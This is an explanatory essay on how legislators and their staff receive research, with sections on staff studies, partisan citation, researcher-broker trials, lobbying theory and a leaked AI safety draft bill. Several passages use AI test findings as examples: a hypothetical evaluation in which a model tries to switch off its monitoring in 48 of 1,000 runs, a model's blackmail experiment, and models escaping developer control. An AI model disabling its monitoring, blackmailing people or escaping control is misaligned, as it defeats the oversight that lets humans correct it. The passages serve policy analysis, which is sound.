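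Two larger agencies now do part of its work. The Congressional Research Service answers questions from members and aides confidentially and writes neutral reports that explain issues without recommending policies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) mainly audits federal programmes, but it also writes technology assessments and created a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center lists other sources that members can turn to, including visiting fellows, universities, the National Academies, think tanks and lobbyists. Both agencies mostly explain or review what others have found, so an aide with a question about a new AI test may get a faster answer from the company that ran it.

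### What leaders tell everybody else

Even a well-staffed legislator can't study most of the bills she votes on. In 2009 Congress passed an economic stimulus bill of more than 1,100 pages, and members received the final text thirteen hours before debate was due to start, according to the publisher Open Road Media.

The political scientist James Curry uses that bill as an example in *Legislating in the Dark* (2015), his book about the House of Representatives. He argues that party leaders and committee chairs know far more than other members about what a bill contains and the politics around it. Ordinary members depend on them for a summary, so they can choose what to stress and what to bury. *Information Control* (Curry 2011), the dissertation behind the book, argues that this gives leaders a power of their own, whereas many scholars had described congressional leaders as weak agents who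 could do only what their members allowed.

Telling members to read the bill would not solve this, because most of them lack the technical knowledge to understand what the bill would do, Curry writes in a piece quoted in LegBranch's *To Be Effective Legislators, Members of Congress Need Expert Resources*. Leaders also control a growing share of the staff who could explain the bill.

Relying on a colleague's summary is reasonable, since nobody has time to master every subject, and it lets a party pass its programme quickly. According to a review of the book in Washington Monthly, Curry thinks the House has given up too much deliberation for that speed. Most members voting on an AI bill will therefore probably learn of a relevant laboratory finding, if at all, from a few lines written for the chair or the party leadership. If those lines leave it out, members will have to weigh what they heard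 in any earlier briefing against the summary in front of them on the day of the vote.

### Which research the parties cite

Committees cite more research than they used to, perhaps because they have fewer experts of their own. The share of US policy documents that cite at least one scientific paper rose from under 20 per cent in 1995 to over 35 per cent in 2020. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) compared how the two parties contributed to this rise by tracing the scientific references in 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearing documents, and in 191,118 publications from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning.

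Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones. When a committee switched from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science 196 more times on average in the next two-year Congress.

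The parties also cite different research. Only 5 to 6 per cent of the cited papers appeared in documents from both parties, about half of what chance would produce. Many papers had only one citation, so they could not have been shared. Among papers that congressional documents cited at least twice, both parties had cited 31 per cent, compared with the 59 per cent expected by chance.

This happens even when both sides write about the same policy. A left-leaning think tank and a right-leaning one each published a paper on the minimum wage. The two papers cited 62 studies between them, and only one study appeared in both. The left-leaning paper mostly cited work on who gains and loses from a higher minimum wage, while the right-leaning paper cited work on jobs.

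Furnas and colleagues also surveyed about 3,500 people who work in and around government, including congressional staff, lobbyists, officials and political journalists. Among Democrats, 96 per cent trusted scientists at least partially to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64 per cent of Republicans. Only 44 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans trusted them completely.

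The gap between the parties' citation counts was largest in hearing documents, which consist mainly of transcripts and witnesses' written statements. Those citations often come from witnesses, so part of the gap may reflect whom each party invites. A citation also doesn't prove that anyone used the paper to make a decision. Furnas and colleagues add that scientists are mostly Democrats and may study questions that Democratic politicians care about, which would give Democrats more to cite.

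Both parties do cite a smaller group of papers. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that these papers are older, more prominent among scientists and less likely to be preprints (papers released before peer review). Computer science had only 20 to 25 per cent of the cross-party citation that chance would produce. In a Northwestern University release about the study, Furnas says that more political topics seem to have more partisan science, but computer science was hardly the most political field in the data, which end in early 2021. The study doesn't explain the low rate in computer science.

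### An AI evaluation report in the same office

Together, the staff studies suggest that a finding gets past staff more easily if it is short, arrives when the office needs it, bears on a bill under consideration and comes from somebody the aide already knows. This inference rests on what aides say about their work, though researchers have since tested parts of it by sending messages and scientists to offices.

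Suppose an AI company publishes a 90-page evaluation of its new model. In one test, researchers gave the model a goal and let it discover that a monitoring program was an obstacle. The model tried to switch the program off in 48 of 1,000 runs.

An aide with an hour to spare will read the summary and probably tell her boss that an AI tried to switch off its own monitoring. She is most likely to leave out how often this happened and how the test was set up. The company could keep those details in by writing the short version itself, in a sentence hardly longer than hers: "In a test designed to tempt it, the model tried to switch off its monitoring in 48 of 1,000 runs."

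Timing is harder to fix. Companies tend to publish evaluations when they release models, whatever Congress is doing that week. By the time a committee marks up a bill, the company may have replaced the model, and an opponent can say the problem is out of date. Committees are also used to research that takes longer to publish. The papers in the 2025 study were about eight years old on average when committees cited them, and fewer than 2 per cent were preprints. A company's evaluation may never appear in a journal.

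If a bill on outside testing is already moving, an office that supports it can put the result of a technical evaluation in a speech the same day. An undecided office needs to know whether the bill would have caught or prevented the behaviour the evaluation found. Evaluations don't usually answer that, because they are designed to measure the model.

Aides may also distrust a result because of who sends it. They may suspect the company of playing down the danger to protect its sales, or of exaggerating it to make its product look powerful. An advocacy group that sends the same result has an obvious interest in the bill. Aides would be less suspicious of a note from the Congressional Research Service or the GAO, but it takes time to write, and somebody in Congress usually has to ask for it first.

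The report would probably be most useful in offices that already want the bill. To be useful in an undecided office, it would need a page on what the bill would change and the name of a researcher who will take calls from staff.

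## Who legislators trust to explain research

An aide who calls a researcher about an AI test usually can't tell whether the answer is right, because she has no time to rerun the experiment and probably lacks the training to spot a flaw in it. But she can judge the researcher by who pays him, whether he wants something from her boss, and whether what he told the office last year held up. The same people come back to the same offices year after year, so a source who misleads an aide risks never getting another call. That gives regular visitors a reason to be careful, but only about claims that somebody will eventually check, which doesn't include a forecast that AI may cause a disaster in ten years.

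Legislators can reasonably judge the messenger first. Suppose a legislator puts the chance that a new model is dangerous at 10 per cent. If her adviser warns her about 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones, his warning should raise her estimate to 50 per cent. If an advocate warns her about every dangerous model and 80 per cent of safe ones, his warning should raise it only to about 12 per cent, even if he describes the same test in the same words. An adviser's warnings carry weight partly because he sometimes tells the office that a model is no cause for concern.

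In interviews for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators to Non-Partisan Research*, state legislators unanimously chose independent research agencies as the best way to get more evidence into health policy. One said it "would be great if academics contacted us more". An opinion piece in Undark (2024) argues that academics are most credible when they are not pushing a political agenda. Its author helped set up the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a service based on that principle.

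### Researchers on call in Congress

The service matches legislators with researchers who study problems the legislators are already working on. Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested it in the US Congress in 2019, in a study reported in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*. They randomly assigned 96 offices to receive either the service or a lighter form of help, research material that was already public.

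In the treated offices, a trained go-between met the aides who handled child and family policy and asked what they were working on and what they needed to know. The go-between then found a small team of researchers in that field and arranged meetings. Offices could ask for fact sheets, briefings, hearing witnesses or comments on a draft bill. The researchers had training in the lobbying rules and did not ask anyone to support a bill.

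In the six months after the service began, the 96 offices introduced 405 bills and resolutions on children and families, 108 of which contained language about research. About 23 per cent more of the treated offices than of the control offices introduced at least one with research language, and about 21 per cent fewer introduced one without any. Treated offices were no more likely to introduce a child and family bill at all. The team had tried only to get more research into bills, not to increase their number.

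The researchers also surveyed the aides. Those in treated offices rated research 7 per cent higher as a way of understanding problems, known as conceptual use. The two groups did not differ in how much they valued research for making a particular decision or for defending a position.

"Research language" is a broad measure, because a bill counted if it either cited a finding or called for a new study. Legislators sometimes order a study to put off a decision. The trial did not measure votes or whether the bills went any further. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, an article by two of the researchers in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that federal behavioural health bills that cited scientific evidence were over three times as likely to become law as those that didn't. This is only a correlation. Experienced staff may be better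 at both citing research and getting bills passed, and both are easier when the parties don't fight over the subject.

The service takes a lot of work per office. In an earlier pilot, about 30 researchers spent roughly 288 hours answering 79 requests from the ten offices matched with researchers, according to Scott, Crowley and colleagues (2024) in *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*. They also cite an independent ethnography in which offices that received the service said they valued working with researchers directly and planned to continue. Most of the other evidence comes from the team that built the service.

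### Emails to state legislators

Email is a cheaper way to reach officials. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Scott, Collier and colleagues (*SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, 2023) tested a programme called SCOPE with US state legislators on health committees. They sent 3,034 legislators and their staff up to 75 emails over about a year, while a control group of 1,016 received none. Each email carried a researcher's name, linked to a short fact sheet and offered to answer questions. Replies went straight to that researcher, and each fact sheet led to an average of about two real exchanges, such as a meeting or a request to testify.

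The researchers measured what legislators posted on social media. Treated legislators wrote 24 per cent more posts about Covid that contained research language, with a margin of error from 4 to 48 per cent. The absolute effect was small. The researchers estimate that the emails produced 789 extra posts, about one for every four treated legislators over sixteen months. About 70 per cent of all legislators wrote no such posts.

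A computer counted the posts by searching for about 200 phrases, so a post that misused a statistic counted as much as one that used it properly. In one category, posts about creating or sharing new knowledge, treated legislators wrote about 69 per cent fewer. (The paper's abstract gives 31 per cent, apparently misreading a ratio of 0.31.) The researchers wonder whether legislators who received plenty of research saw less need for more. The researchers did not look at bills or votes.

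Neither trial shows that trust made the difference. The congressional offices got a helpful go-between, material on a subject they had chosen, and the kind of free labour that paid lobbyists also give their allies. The state legislators got timely summaries as well as a named academic. To isolate the messenger's effect, researchers would have to send the same fact sheet from different sources, such as a university, a company and a campaign group.

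In *Single Conversations Expand Practitioners' Use of Research* (2021), the political scientist Adam Levine describes an experiment that isolated the effect of talking about research. Practitioners working with an international environmental organisation had a decision to make. Some received only research materials, and others also had one conversation about them. The conversation substantially increased their use of the research, probably because it made them more confident that they could apply it. The participants were not legislators, but legislative aides have a similar problem when they understand a finding and don't know what to do with it.

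### Mayors who acted on research, and cities that didn't

Two studies of local government went further and recorded whether officials changed a policy. At first sight they disagree.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, local officials, most of them mayors, could give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States in order to learn the findings of a study of early childhood programmes. On average they gave up tickets worth about 36 dollars. About three quarters of the officials changed their beliefs when they saw the results, and officials gave more weight to larger studies.

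The second experiment concerned tax reminder letters, which are cheap and had worked in earlier trials. The researchers invited 881 mayors, chosen at random from those at a national convention, to a 45-minute session on that evidence. Another 937 mayors, the control group, were not invited. When interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, 32 per cent of those in the control group were using reminders. A mayor's attendance at the session made a municipality about 10 percentage points more likely to use them.

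Only 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended, so the average effect across everyone invited was about 4 points. The effect on those who attended could plausibly be anywhere from roughly zero to 21 points. But finance staff, who had less reason than the mayors to flatter the researchers, reported about the same effect.

The source of the findings probably helped here too. The mayors' own non-partisan association ran the convention where the session took place, a local instructor taught it, and it carried the names of well-known universities. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that mayors might have received findings from another source differently, and that a recommendation from the same people without the research might have worked just as well.

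DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 trials that 30 US cities had run with a behavioural science consultancy between 2015 and 2019. Each trial tested a change to a letter, email or similar message, for example to get more people to pay a bill on time. The cities had helped to design the trials, the changes cost little, and the evidence came from their own residents. Even so, the cities adopted the new wording after only 27 per cent of the trials.

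| Trials | Share that the city adopted |
|---|---|
| Result was negative | 25% |
| Result was positive but not statistically significant | 25% |
| Result was positive and significant | 30% |
| City had not sent this kind of message before the trial | 12% |
| City was already sending the message | 67% |

The strength of the evidence made little difference overall. But the gap between cities that already sent the message and cities that didn't was 55 points, while experts who tried to predict the results had expected 11.

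The Brazilian and US results can both be right, partly because they answer different questions. In Brazil, the researchers compared mayors who had seen evidence with mayors who hadn't. In the US study, every city had evidence, and the researchers tested whether better results led to more adoption. Telling officials about a policy can matter even if they pay little attention to how strongly the evidence supports it.

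The other reason is that a city that already sends a letter only has to change the words, while one that sent a letter just for the trial has to find staff, a budget line and somebody to remember it next year, and most didn't. In cities with an existing message, officials did respond to evidence. They adopted 90 per cent of the changes with a significant result and 45 per cent of those without one, though that comparison rests on only 21 trials. DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found that evidence had more effect in municipalities that were already sending reminders, although another explanation would fit those data too.

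Who receives the evidence may also matter. DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would have helped them adopt successful changes. The employees said it would have helped most if decision-makers had made the changes a priority, and they rated stronger evidence among the least useful. The Brazilian session reached the decision-makers themselves.

Legislatures have no exact equivalent of a standing letter, but some bills are similar. Congress passes a defence policy bill every year, and adding an AI testing requirement to it is much easier than starting a new law. If the city results also hold for legislatures, a trusted researcher will achieve more with an office already working on such a bill than with one that would have to start a new one.

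### Whether officials defer to experts from the other side

Trust in scientists as a group differs by party in the United States, as the survey of people working in and around government showed, but Republican officials may still accept particular findings. Nathan Lee, a political scientist, tested this in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2022), using a national survey of local and state policymakers. He chose established expert findings on three policy debates so that some would be welcome to Democrats and others to Republicans. He compared officials who saw a finding with officials who didn't, and also compared the same officials' answers before and after seeing one.

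The officials moved towards the evidence on both kinds of issue, in their beliefs and their policy preferences. People may answer a general question about scientists along party lines and still accept a specific result that is relevant to their town. Like most survey experiments, Lee's could not show what officials would do after a party leader, a donor or a trusted colleague told them something different.

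Experts also largely agreed on his findings. But experts on AI disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and which laws would help, so a legislator who wants to defer to them still has to choose which ones to trust. An opponent of a bill can find a well-qualified computer scientist to testify against it. A narrower claim, such as how often a model misbehaved in a given test, is harder to dispute because other researchers can repeat the test.

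### Messengers for AI findings

Clark, who answered Dunn's question about the blackmail experiment, worked for the company that had built the model. He knew the research better than almost anyone else the committee could have called, but he also had a product to defend. Legislators who want to hear from someone with less at stake have three main alternatives.

The first is a policy fellow in a congressional office, usually paid by an outside body. A fellow is present when aides discuss a bill, so she can build the kind of relationship that Crowley and colleagues tried to create. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society, has placed scientists in Congress since the 1970s. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a newer non-profit, places specialists in AI and other emerging technologies.

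In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon's main funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Critics argued that the fellows were drawing Congress towards speculative disasters and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also said that strict licensing rules would suit the leading AI companies, and that the foundation had ties to those companies because it had given money to OpenAI and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Two months later Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were helping to pay for AI fellows whom the scientific society had placed in the Senate, which raised the opposite worry, that fellows would go easy on the industry.

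Defenders say Congress needs the expertise and has not paid for enough of it. Horizon says it takes no policy positions and that the host office directs a fellow's work. Defenders also argue that without fellows, many offices would depend more on lobbyists, whose funding is no more neutral, and that a donor and a fellow may share a worry about AI because both have thought about it, not because the donor bought the fellow's opinion. Critics can answer that a donor doesn't need to instruct fellows if a programme recruits people who already agree with him, and that an office with one AI specialist hears only one person's view of what matters.

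Nobody seems to have measured whether offices with AI fellows write different bills or vote differently. If AI fellows resemble the science fellows, who used research for mostly the same purposes as ordinary staff, they may have less influence over their offices than the critics fear or the defenders hope. A programme with more willing offices than fellows could test this by assigning fellows to offices by lottery.

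The second alternative is an independent evaluator such as METR, an American non-profit that tests what AI models can do without human help, including potentially dangerous tasks. METR relies on donations and says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although companies have given it access to models and free computing. Sceptics worry that an evaluator may be too gentle if it needs a company's permission to test that company's next model, or too harsh if its staff and donors are already alarmed about AI.

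METR's defenders can point to its published methods and its reassuring results. In August 2025, it judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through the routes it had examined. A legislator has more reason to listen to an evaluator's warning about one model if she knows it has cleared others.

Government institutes are the third alternative. Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce both test advanced models. Taxpayers fund them, which avoids the argument over donors, and governments can give institute staff access to classified information. But ministers and presidents set the institutes' priorities, and in 2025 both governments removed "safety" from the institutes' names. Opposition legislators may therefore suspect the institutes of finding what the government wants. Both institutes have also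 depended largely on companies agreeing to be tested.

Because each of these messengers has a different weakness, a legislator learns more when two of them agree than when one is emphatic. If a company and an evaluator trusted by its critics both report that a model tried to switch off its monitoring in about 5 per cent of runs, she doesn't have to decide which to believe. She should still ask whether they ran separate tests, because if both used the same flawed scenario, their agreement wouldn't confirm the finding.

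## Lobbying as help for legislators who already agree

Lobbyists bring legislators a lot of evidence, and they also ask for support on bills, which the researchers whom Crowley and colleagues sent to congressional offices did not do. They mostly visit legislators who already agree with them, as scholars of US trade policy noticed in the early 1960s. This was a puzzle for decades, because lobbyists seem to have little to gain from talking to allies instead of undecided legislators.

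### Three theories of lobbying

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) proposes that lobbyists mainly help legislators do what they already want to do. In exchange theories, by contrast, lobbyists buy votes, usually with campaign contributions. In persuasion theories, they change legislators' minds by sharing information that legislators lack, such as what local voters want or what a bill would do. Under either of these theories, lobbyists should concentrate on undecided legislators, since they don't need to win votes they already have.

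| Theory | What the lobbyist provides | Whom he should approach most |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Campaign money in return for a vote | Undecided legislators |
| Persuasion | Information meant to change a legislator's mind | Undecided legislators and, in some versions, wavering allies |
| Legislative subsidy | Research, drafting, speeches, news of what other legislators plan | Committed allies, especially those who can move a bill |

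Hall and Deardorff argue that theories of lobbying as an exchange of money for votes fit the US evidence poorly. Political action committees, which collect donations and pass them to candidates, give most to legislators who already agree with them. The typical contribution was well under $1,000. One study they cite estimated that farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by only $180, which would mean legislators sold their votes for almost nothing. Legislators also make time for think tanks and public interest groups that have no money to offer.

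Persuasion theories don't explain why lobbyists spend so much time with firm supporters. Austen-Smith and Wright suggested in 1994 that lobbyists visit allies to counteract lobbying by the other side. That would explain visits to wavering allies, but not to the firmest ones. Persuasion theories also don't explain why lobbyists bring long reports and draft amendments. A legislator who only has to vote yes or no can follow her party, her colleagues and her own polls, so she has little use for this material unless she is trying to write or change the bill.

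### A legislator with a hundred hours

In Hall and Deardorff's model, a legislator has to work to influence policy, and she and her staff have limited time. She divides her effort among the several issues she cares about. The lobbyist works on one issue and has time and expertise to spare.

Suppose a member and her staff have 100 hours and spend 20 of them on AI. Each hour produces one unit of progress, so she makes 20 units of progress on AI and 80 on everything else. A lobbyist who works on AI then offers to match every hour her office spends on the issue with an hour of his own. When her aide works on an amendment, he supplies draft wording, arguments and a count of likely supporters. Her 20 hours now produce 40 units of progress on AI, though her goals haven't changed. The same offer would produce nothing for a member who spends no time on AI, because the lobbyist would have no hours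 to match.

This is why Hall and Deardorff compare lobbying to a matching grant, in which a donor adds to whatever the recipient puts in. An unconditional gift does much less. Suppose the lobbyist instead hands over 20 hours of finished work on AI. The member effectively has 120 hours, and if she still wants to put a fifth of her effort into AI, she aims for 24 units. She uses his 20 hours, adds four of her own and moves her other 16 hours to different issues. The gift raises progress on AI by four units, while 20 hours of matching help raises it by 20.

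The member may not keep her own hours at 20 when matching help arrives. Whether she does depends on how readily she trades progress on one issue for progress on another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the family of utility functions that Hall and Deardorff use, help that doubles what an hour achieves multiplies the ratio of her AI hours to her other hours by 2^(σ−1).

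| σ | Her hours on AI | Progress on AI | Progress on other issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 30 | 85 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

Progress on AI rises in every row. In the last row it rises partly because she neglects other issues.

Hall and Deardorff predict that lobbyists will give the most help to the allies who care most about an issue, because those allies make more progress with the same help. With the unconditional gift, a member who already spends half her time on AI would make 10 more units of progress from the same 20 hours, instead of four. Hall and Deardorff also predict that lobbyists will favour allies whose work produces the most progress, such as committee chairs.

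The prediction that lobbyists prefer their keenest allies is less secure for matching help. By the formula in the paper's appendix, when σ is 1, each hour the lobbyist spends adds as much progress with a lukewarm ally as with a keen one. When σ is above 1, it adds more with the lukewarm ally, who has more hours left to shift to the issue. A keen ally can still absorb more help, and one busy office is probably easier to look after than ten half-interested ones. But the model explains why lobbyists avoid opponents better than it explains why they would prefer their keenest supporters.

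### When lobbyists do approach the undecided

Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds. They expect this when a legislator has no strong view, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt. They think this combination is uncommon because most legislators' positions are hard to shift and committees settle much of a bill before any public vote.

A lobbyist can work through allies by telling a friendly legislator which colleagues are wavering and what worries them, so that she can talk to them herself. A study that compared legislators' votes with their lobbying contacts would miss this effect, since the lobbyist may never have met the member who switched.

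Hall and Miler (2008) argue that when interest groups object to an agency's decision, they also help legislators who are willing to intervene. Monitoring an agency takes a lot of work, and legislators otherwise have little incentive to do it. An AI company that objected to a Commerce Department rule could, for instance, draft a friendly member's questions to the department.

### Why a legislator might believe a lobbyist

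A legislator can learn from a lobbyist even when she knows he wants something. *Lobbying and asymmetric information* (Potters and van Winden, 1992) models a policymaker who fully understands that an interest group may misreport or hide what it knows. When their interests partly conflict, the group can influence her only if sending a message costs it something and its preferences point in the right direction.

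Suppose a campaign group knows whether a new AI model is dangerous, and a legislator wants to pass a testing bill only if it is. The group wants the bill either way, but the bill is worth 10 to the group if the model is dangerous and only 4 if it is safe. If warning her is free, the group will warn her in both cases and she learns nothing. If a credible warning requires a study that costs 6, the group will pay for it only when the model is dangerous, so she can infer the danger from the payment without reading the study. By this kind of reasoning, Potters and van Winden can conclude that the characteristics of the group, not the content of its message, change what the policymaker does.

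Suppose the warning comes from a rival company that would gain 10 from the bill if the model is safe and selling well, but only 4 if the model is dangerous and likely to fail anyway. The company would pay for the study only if the model were safe, so the study can't persuade the legislator that the model is dangerous.

By the same logic, a company's alarming results about its own product are more believable if they drive customers away than if they attract them.

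The risk of being caught can also keep a lobbyist honest. *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information* (Rasmusen 1993) considers politicians who would like to rely on what lobbyists know without verifying it. They don't have to check every claim to deter lying. For example, if a false claim would gain a lobbyist something worth 4, and getting caught would lose him future access worth 20, he would lose more than he gained on average once aides checked more than one claim in five. An AI company doesn't face this risk when it makes a claim that only it can test.

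The subsidy model makes deception less of a worry, because a lobbyist has little reason to mislead a legislator who shares his aims. But both have reason to leave out anything that would weaken the legislator's speech. If lobbyists meet only with allies, as Hall and Deardorff expect, nobody in the meeting is likely to ask how many times the researchers ran the test.

### What donors and think tanks get from congressional offices

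*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment on whether political donors get easier access to US House offices. In summer 2013, the liberal organisation CREDO Action was seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical and asked for meetings with 191 representatives, all from one party, who had not cosponsored it. About a dozen CREDO members in each district, all of them campaign donors, had agreed to attend. The researchers randomly chose about a third of the offices to receive an email that described these people as local campaign donors. The rest received the same email with the word "constituents" instead.

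| Most senior person who met the group | Described as constituents (127 offices) | Described as donors (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| The representative | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The representative or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were more than three times as likely as constituents to meet a senior official. Few representatives attended the meetings themselves. Five of 64 met donors and three of 127 met constituents, a gap that chance could produce about 7 per cent of the time. The differences for senior officials as a group are much less likely to be due to chance.

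The experiment shows that money can buy a better meeting, but not that the meeting changes what the representative does. The House never voted on the bill. Nine of the representatives cosponsored it during the study, the same share of each group, but nine is too few to detect an effect. The emails also didn't say that anyone had given to the representative being contacted, so her staff may have seen the donors as future contributors, or as people with more expertise or stronger opinions.

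Furnas, LaPira and colleagues (2023), in *More than Mere Access*, showed 436 congressional aides a description of a request, varying who was asking, what they wanted and what evidence they offered. Aides were no more likely to agree to meet donors or lobbyists than to meet ordinary constituents.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the real House offices, donors and constituents were also about equally likely to get some kind of meeting, but the meetings differed in who from the office attended. Aides may also be reluctant to admit in a survey that donors get special treatment, whereas a field experiment would detect it.

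The aides were more likely to use the information, and to recommend acting on it, when it came from a think tank that shared their ideology. The effect was strongest among ideological extremists and strong partisans. Aides also thought that information from a like-minded think tank represented what voters wanted, although a think tank has no special knowledge of the district. The preference for like-minded sources roughly fits the subsidy theory, which predicts that offices use help from people who share their aims. But it doesn't show that the help led the offices to do more, which is the theory's main claim.

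### What an AI demonstration gives an ally

For a legislator who already works on AI, a demonstration saves time. It gives her a sentence for a speech, a subject and a witness for a hearing, and a problem that a bill can address. If a test shows a model trying to switch off its monitoring, her staff can draft a clause that requires companies to test for this behavior and report the results.

A striking example is likely to add less to a legislator's work on AI than draft bill text. If she was already going to give a speech on AI, the example saves her staff an hour, which they may use for something else, so it works like an unconditional gift. Draft bill text is closer to a matching grant, because her staff have to work on it with the lobbyist, find cosponsors and negotiate with the committee.

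A member who spends no time on AI can watch the same demonstration and do nothing. It might frighten her into spending some time on the subject, but that would be persuasion, and the lobbyist's help would become useful only afterwards.

### The draft bill that Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had given to a small number of congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said that policymakers had wanted to see its earlier proposals written as a bill, and that the draft went to offices already working on the issue (quoted in thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). His description closely fits the idea of a legislative subsidy, though it is the company's own account.

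*October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft would have independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department assess the most advanced models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal court to block a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws, including California's SB 53. Developers' other duties would include publishing transparency reports, protecting whistleblowers and reporting critical safety incidents, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

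Many AI safety advocates attacked the draft. Their main comparison was the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, sets out the objections:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer companies the cheapest and least demanding audit.
- The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do, but the draft doesn't tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.
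- State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said this would probably make blocking a model harder than it is under existing law.
- The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

Hashim also thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its rules on company security and its treatment of models that escape containment. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading AI companies had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

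Cimino replied that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI bill that doesn't limit state or federal regulation. He said the company would rewrite the part on state laws to give states a clearer role, and would reconsider the risk thresholds. thezvi objected that a company that opens with a compromise makes it the starting point for negotiation. The defence is that a bill Congress won't pass wouldn't block any models either.

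The subsidy model helps explain why the wording matters so much. Hall and Deardorff assume that the lobbyist and the legislator want the same thing. They note that this may fail in the details, when two people share a goal but disagree about which policy would reach it. Anthropic and a member worried about AI may both want a federal safety law, yet disagree about who should be able to stop a model and on what grounds. A member with plenty of expert staff would notice the difference, but one without them might introduce a clause on court orders that she would never have written herself, because it came with the rest of the bill. The leak let outside lawyers read the draft for her, which usually doesn't happen when a lobbyist gives text to a few offices in confidence.

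### Campaign briefings and industry money

Some campaigners approach legislators who have never worked on AI. ControlAI, a London-based non-profit, meets British parliamentarians, explains why some experts think advanced AI could cause human extinction, and asks them to sign a statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful systems. It says it briefed more than 70 lawmakers between late 2024 and May 2025, and that more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties, including members of the House of Lords, had signed by December 2025.

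If those figures are right, persuading uncommitted legislators is easier than the subsidy theory suggests, at least on a subject where few of them have taken sides. But ControlAI reports its own results, and legislators who accepted a meeting about AI risk were probably more open to the message than those who declined. Signing a statement is also a small commitment. It records a member's position, much as cosponsoring a bill does, but takes none of the hours the member would need to get a bill through. ControlAI could measure the effect of its briefings by choosing at random whom to invite first.

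ControlAI also encourages citizens to write to their representatives. Hall and Deardorff expect such campaigns to make strong supporters work harder, because more voters will notice, and to make strong opponents less active without changing their position. Only members near the middle might change sides. A count of supporters can easily miss the drop in opposition, which could matter a great deal to a bill that those opponents would otherwise have fought in committee.

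Technology companies lobby heavily too. Federal disclosures show that Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying on all subjects in 2024, while OpenAI spent about $1.8 million, up from $260,000 in 2023. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others backed Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws and started with commitments of more than $100 million. By contrast, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

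Under the subsidy theory, the effect of lobbying money depends on how many hours of useful help it buys and which members receive that help, so total spending doesn't show the effect. Help probably achieves more when it goes to members who want to stop a bill, because a bill has to get through every stage to pass, and opponents need to block it at only one. For example, a committee chair who opposes an AI bill needs only a few good arguments for leaving it off the agenda.

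Hall and Deardorff worry that this kind of influence can shift a legislator's attention without corrupting her. A member who accepts a lobbyist's help is pursuing her own goals and has no reason to feel compromised. But if her aide stops other work to take up the offer, some issue lower on her list gets less attention, and neither of them may ever know which one. Groups that can afford lobbyists therefore get more of Congress's time than groups that can't. An AI safety campaign with wealthy donors has this advantage as much as a technology company does.

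## How politicians read evidence that contradicts them

Lobbyists mostly take evidence to legislators who will welcome it. A legislator who would rather the evidence were wrong may interpret it to fit what she already believes or wants, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. They distinguish between wanting the right answer and wanting a particular answer. Most people want both to some degree, and even those who strongly want a particular answer can't make themselves believe just anything.

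A legislator can also reject evidence for good reasons. She may already know of a lot of evidence for the opposite conclusion, or have grounds to distrust whoever produced the new evidence. An observer can mistake either reason for stubbornness.

### Wishes and doubts in a formula

One way to separate them is to write down how far a piece of evidence should move a reader and then add a term for what she wants to be true:

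log-odds after = log-odds before + log(likelihood ratio) + motive

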